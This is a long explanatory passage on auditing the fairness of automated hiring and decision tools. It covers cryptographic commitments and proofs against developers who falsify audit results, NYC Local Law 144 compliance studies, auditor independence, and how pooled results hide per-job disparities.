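| On-site inspection | Nothing the auditor looks at, but no copies leave | What was on the developer's computer that day | Travel, supervision and staff time |
| Remote execution | Everything except approved results | Very little without a further check | Mock data and code review |
| Secure hardware | Weights from the auditor, test cases from the developer | Which program and model ran in the enclave | Trust in the manufacturer |
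| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and private data | That the stated result follows from the hidden inputs | Computing time and specialist engineering |

### From the audited model to the live answer

None of these protections, used only during the audit, ties the audited model to the one people meet afterwards. For that, the developer needs a **commitment**, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. A simple version uses a hash function H, like the ones that identify files in a lineage:

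commitment = H(model files, secret random number)

*zkLLMPoT* points out that compressed weights take so few values that, without the random number, an auditor who guessed a row of weights could calculate its commitment and confirm the guess.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, propose an order of steps for such an audit. For a hiring tool, with checks on live decisions added, it would run as follows:

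1. **Commit.** The developer freezes version 3.2, including the code that prepares the CVs and the cutoff score, and gives the auditor the commitment.
2. **Sample.** Only now does the auditor draw a fresh set of test applications and send it to the developer.
3. **Prove.** The developer runs the model and proves two things: that the gap is within the tolerance, and that the model it used matches the commitment.
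4. **Release.** Each applicant receives a decision and a receipt that fixes the application and the answer.
5. **Check.** The auditor picks receipts at random, and the developer proves that the committed model gives those answers to those applications.

The developer must commit to a model before it learns the test data. Luck and colleagues showed that if a dishonest developer knows the test data first, a model can pass with over 99% accuracy and still be right on less than 30% of new cases. The proof is valid, but only for the cases in the test. Six of the nine published systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this. Public benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for such a proof, as are test sets the developer has seen in an earlier audit.

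With fresh data, the auditor can also calculate how far the result applies beyond the test. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most t + d, where d is a small allowance for chance. The probability of passing a model whose true error is above t + 2d is then at most:

2 × e^(−2nd²)

Here n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and an allowance of two percentage points, this probability is below 0.1%. Luck and colleagues derive similar guarantees for the demographic parity gap.

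The last step needs surprisingly few receipts. If the developer used another model for 5% of applicants, and every such answer failed the check, a random sample of 60 receipts would catch at least one about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer switched models for only 1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 300 receipts.

Franzese and colleagues built a system like this. Users give the auditor a commitment to their query, so the developer can't alter its records before the audit. The slow proofs come later, so users wait only 0.23 seconds. An earlier system produced a proof before each answer, so users waited about four minutes, even for a model with only 130 parameters. In the newer system, the number of queries to check also stays roughly constant as the service grows.

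Every update to the model needs a new commitment and a new audit. A language model that gives different answers to the same request could fail the check even if it is the model that was audited, so it would have to run in a repeatable mode. The check will also fail if an employer changes the cutoff score, which is useful to know but is not the developer's fault.

The auditor should also make sure nobody has selected the test cases to suit the developer. Uddin and colleagues propose that a bank commit to its full pool of applications before a public source of random numbers determines which ones enter the test. The prototype they tested included neither this step nor a separate commitment to the model's weights.

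### Using what the auditor already knows

Many auditors will have no proofs or enclaves, only the developer's answers. Goyal and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers alone did not reveal careful falsification, so the auditor needs something to compare them with. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor with a private set of cases whose correct answers are known. The auditor checks whether the developer's answers are fair and whether they are plausible, meaning that they contain no more errors than a good model would make.

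The hiring tool from the earlier example shows why this can work. It screened 1,000 people from each group, selected 45% of group A and 24% of group B, and got 13.5% of its answers wrong. To report equal selection rates, the developer would have to change at least 210 answers, and more than half of those changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The error rate would rise to at least 15%, or to about 22% if the developer chose which answers to change at random. An auditor who accepts error rates of up to 17% would probably notice.

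Auditors have to keep their test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset gives no protection against such answers.

The chance of detection also depends on how unequal the correct answers are between the groups and on the error rate the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers are perfectly equal between the groups, a developer can make its answers look fair by moving them closer to the truth, and the method detects nothing. On hard tasks, even answers that haven't been falsified contain many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate a high error rate, and a developer can falsify answers without exceeding it.

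The experiments support this. In many cases a dishonest developer could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. In the easy task of telling whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the gap the developer could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor asked more questions. In the other three tests, including two that involved predicting employment, some unfairness remained hidden even with 5,000 questions.

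The method assumes that an honest model will always look plausible. This is doubtful if the "correct" answers come from prejudiced managers. If a developer had corrected the prejudice, its model would give different answers, and the developer might look dishonest.

### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, from August 2026, takes another approach, which is to stop the developer from knowing which answers the auditor will use. If the developer does know, very few changes are enough. The minimum is:

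changes ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × people in the smaller group

With 200 people in each group, a developer could hide one percentage point of excess disparity by changing two answers.

In the new protocol, the developer and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The developer answers all of them and deposits a code that fixes the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection using private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the wanted answer and a 0 for every other. The developer multiplies each answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results, none of which it can read. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the wanted answer. The developer doesn't learn which answer the auditor retrieved, and the auditor doesn't learn the others.

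The auditor also includes a few check cases whose real answers are already known, for instance because someone obtained them as an ordinary user. If the developer falsified m of n answers and the auditor has k checks, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

1 − (1 − qm ÷ n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a check. More falsified answers make detection more likely. The researchers simulated a developer that wanted to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 checks:

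| Dataset and groups | Falsified answers, known cases | Falsified answers, hidden cases | Chance of detection, known cases | Chance of detection, hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (social media posts), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The technique is cheap. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a small table and 3.6 seconds from one of eight gigabytes.

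The fourfold increase in falsified answers somewhat overstates the benefit, because the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set and the share of false answers only doubled. The higher numbers of falsified answers are enough to make the developer fairly confident of passing, but they are not a proven minimum. In the COMPAS test for race, falsifying about 78 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, would bring the gap down to the tolerance. But the developer would then fail about half the time, because the auditor's random selection would often show a gap slightly above the tolerance.

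The protocol works badly when one group is small or the gap is narrow, as the HateDay result shows. It also needs candidate cases that resemble the people the system serves, because the developer knows the whole set and can still falsify answers to all of it. Hiding which cases are selected makes cheating harder, but the auditor cannot directly expose it without check cases from an independent source.

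### How much can change after the audit

A developer could also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do in the worst case. Like Godinot and colleagues, they assume that the new model has to repeat the old one's answers only on the audited cases. The company can then increase the demographic parity gap by at least:

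(N − B) ÷ s

In this formula, N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor can test, and s is the size of the larger group. If N is smaller than B, the guaranteed increase is zero.

For the hiring tool, the company could widen the gap by selecting the 550 rejected people in group A and rejecting the 240 selected people in group B, so N is 790. If the auditor tests 200 people, all from those 790, the gap can still grow by (790 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 59 percentage points, from 21 to 80. A random 200 of the 2,000 applicants would include only about 79 of the 790, and the gap could then reach 92 points. However, an auditor who also wants an accurate estimate of the current gap can't test only people from the 790, because they aren't a representative sample of the applicants.

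These figures apply to a company whose model can fit any pattern of answers and an auditor who tests it only once. Godinot and colleagues had already found that real models are less flexible. When Verma, Manisha and Gujar tried logistic regression on COMPAS data, testing more than about 50 people left the company very little room to deviate. The deviations for neural networks were also well below the theoretical bound.

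The bound is therefore a good reason to use commitments, even though it poorly predicts what companies will do. Testing more people closes the gap slowly, and in the hiring example the auditor would have to test at least 790 well-chosen people to rule out any increase. Checking 60 live receipts against a commitment would do more to stop a company from replacing its model.

### What no proof can settle

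A proof shows that someone did the agreed calculation correctly, but people still have to decide whether it was the right calculation. The developer of the US health-care algorithm could have given a cryptographically sound proof that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, even though cost was the wrong target. The hiring tool could come with a proof that its true-positive rates are equal, and an applicant who saw only that proof would not learn that the tool's impact ratio is 0.53.

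The test data need the same scrutiny. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in their mortgage records had distorted the measured gap. They noticed because the code also disrupted the proof software. They then traced the cause and published a rule for cleaning the data. If the software had run without problems, it would have certified the wrong figure. An auditor should therefore examine the data, the cleaning rules and the choice of metric before anyone starts building a proof. This may require on-site or remote access.

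Cryptography also can't make a reviewer independent or careful. According to Uddin and colleagues, careless sign-off by supposedly independent reviewers is arguably the main way that oversight of US banks' models fails in practice. A digital signature can prove that the audit was approved with a separate person's key, but not that the person read the audit.

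## Who audits, and what mandatory audits have achieved

Good tools and full access achieve little if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems, and most auditors are paid by the company they audit. The main test of mandatory audits under these conditions is New York City's law, which has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. So far, few employers have posted an audit, many posted audits leave out important data, and the city has hardly enforced the law. Some of the clearest cases of developers correcting a biased product followed audits that researchers did on their own initiative.

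### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before launch. They illustrate it with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

In **scoping**, the auditors review the system's purpose, similar products elsewhere and the principles the company has promised to follow, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. Independent experts and people from marginalised groups should take part, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

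In **mapping**, the auditors record who built each part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail. A false positive from the child-abuse tool could break up a family that would have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child in danger. The photo booth could exclude people who smile less, including some autistic people.

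**Artifact collection** means checking that the product team's documents exist, including datasheets and model cards. If some are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write them. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures shows a fair balance of women and men, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger.

Testing starts with the highest risks. Auditors choose inputs likely to make the system fail, including data about people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

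In **reflection**, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the remaining risks. They also compile a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

At this last stage, the company's leaders can stop a release because of what the audit found, but the procedure doesn't give the auditors a veto. The photo booth goes ahead once the team has, for example, retrained the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. The child-abuse tool may be stalled or cancelled if the team can't carry out its plan. Raji and colleagues don't specify how close to parity a system must come. A company that uses their procedure should decide during scoping how large a gap it will accept, so that it isn't still arguing about this close to the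 launch date.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" calls the audit process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which suits few AI teams. It also accepts that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warns that an audit can turn into reputation management.

### Four kinds of auditor

For most hiring tools in the EU, the provider's own staff will be the only people required to assess the system before release. The other main auditors are hired firms, regulators, and researchers or journalists who investigate uninvited.

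| Auditor | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, including rejected models | Weak, because the company can dismiss them | Only with the company's permission |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, because the client chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator | Potentially a great deal, but often too few technical staff | Strong towards the company, less so towards politicians | Usually good, within confidentiality rules |
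| Uninvited researchers and journalists | Mostly outputs and public documents | Strong | Free in principle, but with a risk of legal threats |

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Outsider Oversight* of how each kind of auditor can fail. They report that Google blocked internal researchers from publishing criticism of large language models and dismissed them, though Google said one of them had resigned. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other hiring tests, hired the consultancy ORCAA to do an audit. ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report.

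Regulators can miss bias as well. The US standards institute NIST had tested face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did so in 2019, after the Gender Shades study, it found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Researchers who audit companies uninvited can face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

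There is good evidence from other industries that payment affects what auditors report. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The strongest evidence comes from Esther Duflo and colleagues' two-year randomised trial with environmental auditors in India. Auditors paid from a common pool reported pollution more accurately than auditors paid by the factories, and the factories then polluted less. The trial also assigned the pool-paid auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment alone may not explain the whole improvement.

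Requiring auditors to change clients regularly has had mixed results. A new auditor brings a fresh view but needs time to learn how the company's data fit together, and that learning can be a large part of the work in an AI audit.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the audit reports a selection rate and an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median instead of a selection rate.

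Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and comply fully, although other discrimination laws would apply. The theory is that job seekers will avoid biased employers and that employers will choose fairer tools to attract applicants. The audits also leave out age and disability.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same model, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The accounting firm PwC posted its *Independent bias audit* (2026) but reserved the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool. It is still an example of an audit before use,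 since the auditor worked from the company's historical data and finished on 21 May 2026, almost four weeks before the tool's earliest release date.

Employers also choose and pay the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But in practice the auditor may have little choice about access, because a vendor usually holds the model and the training data, and the law binds only the employer.

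### The search for posted audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

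These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have hidden the report. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

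An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The same auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8.

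### What the posted audits contain

For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio puts an audit among the 53%.

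Missing group data make many of the better ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each group's selection rate:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

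Suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants (450 of 1,000), an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 37.5% (450 of 1,200) and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.08. Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since everyone with missing data would have to belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

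The rules allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also allow invented "test data" if there are too few real records. About one in six reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces near-equal rates for every group whatever the real tool does.

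The median rule for scoring tools causes another problem, because few employers interview as many as half of their applicants. Imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

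### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. This is a weak method because applicants who don't know that a tool screened them won't know to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the reviewers checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular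 trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts many of these audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised improvements. The department has also become tougher overall. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. More inspections would show how many employers ignore the law, but they would not improve the audits of employers that comply.

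### How a tool can pass overall and fail for particular jobs

Even an honest audit with complete data can miss a large disparity if it combines results from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not.

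When the team pooled all the positions, the model recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, well above the 0.8 needed to pass. The vendor's own researchers had earlier reached a similar result. The team then tested each position separately and counted a failure only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of tests, so that no more than about 5% of the failures should be false alarms.

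| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Why did the pooled figures hide this? A group's pooled selection rate is an average of its rates for each job, weighted by where its members applied:

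pooled rate = sum over all jobs of (share of the group's applications sent to the job × the group's selection rate for the job)

Opposite disparities can therefore cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs, in an interview with Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. The disparities don't even have to point in opposite directions. In this invented example, both jobs disadvantage group B:

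| | Group A: selected ÷ applicants | Group B: selected ÷ applicants | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 0.75 |
| Job Y | 240 ÷ 800 = 30% | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% | 1.00 |

The total looks equal because more of group B applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling can also make two fair jobs look biased if one group applies mostly for the more selective one.

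Dilution was probably important in the pymetrics data too. In the positions that failed for Black applicants, the shortfall was 11,513 recommendations on 39,986 applications, or about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black candidates, it is only about 7 points. Grouping positions by type of occupation also hid most of the failures. The impact ratio for Black applicants to management jobs was 0.87, although about one in seven of those positions failed.

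US guidelines already call for assessing adverse impact job by job. Local Law 144's guidance does not address the difference between this and pooling jobs together, and its worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately. Many positions would then have too few people to test, so an auditor would still need the pooled figures, but should not assume that a pooled pass means every job passes.

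The study also casts doubt on testing that stops when training ends. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built under a constraint against adverse impact. Some models still failed with real applicants, possibly because people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the data used to check the model.

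These results have limits. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, the results from games may not apply to CV screening, and many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Comparing each group with the best-performing group also tends to exaggerate gaps slightly, because the best result is partly due to chance. The researchers could not tell whether the models predicted job performance, so they could not say whether an employer would have a legal defence.

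Even a careful audit of each position would miss another harm, which is that some applicants are not recommended for any position they apply to. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so none of them could discover this alone. The researchers could because pymetrics gave them data from all its clients and agreed that it could not edit, restrict or veto their work. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

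A vendor that does cooperate may not be liable for a failure. Bana told Dunham that the legal exposure sits with the employer. That may be changing. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant who says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions, sued the software company, and a judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer. If that view prevails, vendors will have a stronger reason to audit the model for each job before an employer uses it.

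### Who may call themselves an auditor, and who pays

Three states passed laws in 2026 on the quality or use of outside AI auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers, though for catastrophic risk. The other two are more relevant to bias. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, summarises them:

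- California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations.
- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

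The coalition presents all this mainly as oversight of frontier models, whereas *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026) reports on the Californian bills as oversight of workplace AI. For hiring tools, the standards will matter more than the register, because a registered auditor could still pool every job and test on random scores if the standards allowed it. AB 1405 might also cause harm if courts read "audit" broadly, because unpaid academics and journalists have found some of the worst cases of bias and few of them would think to register.

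None of these measures, as the coalition describes them, changes who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier developers goes further. It would make auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and standardise contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. A new non-profit body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done for US financial auditors since the collapse of Enron. On payment, Brundage and colleagues say only that people should urgently explore alternatives to fees from the audited company.

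Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that companies pay into a central fund. New York could do this for hiring tools without changing what an audit contains. The city would take on some administrative work, and employers could no longer choose an auditor who knows their systems.

An outside evaluator can also work inside a developer for months and learn almost as much as an employee. Whether the evaluator stays independent depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose letting the company correct factual errors and redact secrets from the public version, while its board receives the full report. Their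 plan is about safety and security, so the contract would have to explicitly add testing for ordinary bias.

### Do audits change products?

Critics argue that an audit can make a harmful system look respectable. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim, even if true, would not address the lawsuits over how the company collected people's photographs. A system that is equally accurate for all groups may also make surveillance of everyone more effective.

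Some New York audits have served a similar purpose. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

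The best evidence on the other side is the follow-up to Gender Shades, *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Raji and Buolamwini retested the three services from the first study with the same set of photographs, and added two companies that the first study had not named:

| Service | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
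| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, made about as many errors as the three named companies had made the first time, which suggests that the named companies' gains didn't simply reflect improvement across the industry. This is strong evidence that publicity prompted at least some of the correction, although the comparison wasn't randomised and the named companies may have worked on the kind of photograph they knew critics would use. The manufacturer of the US health-care algorithm also worked on a fix after outside researchers showed that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients by predicting cost.

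New York's audits are public too, so publication alone doesn't explain these successes. The Gender Shades researchers chose the test and the photographs, named the products, compared competitors directly and later retested the products. A New York employer chooses its auditor, may post pooled results from other companies, and can replace last year's report with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 update to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Because the reports often omitted the tool's version number, they could not tell whether a ratio had improved because the vendor changed the tool or because different people applied.
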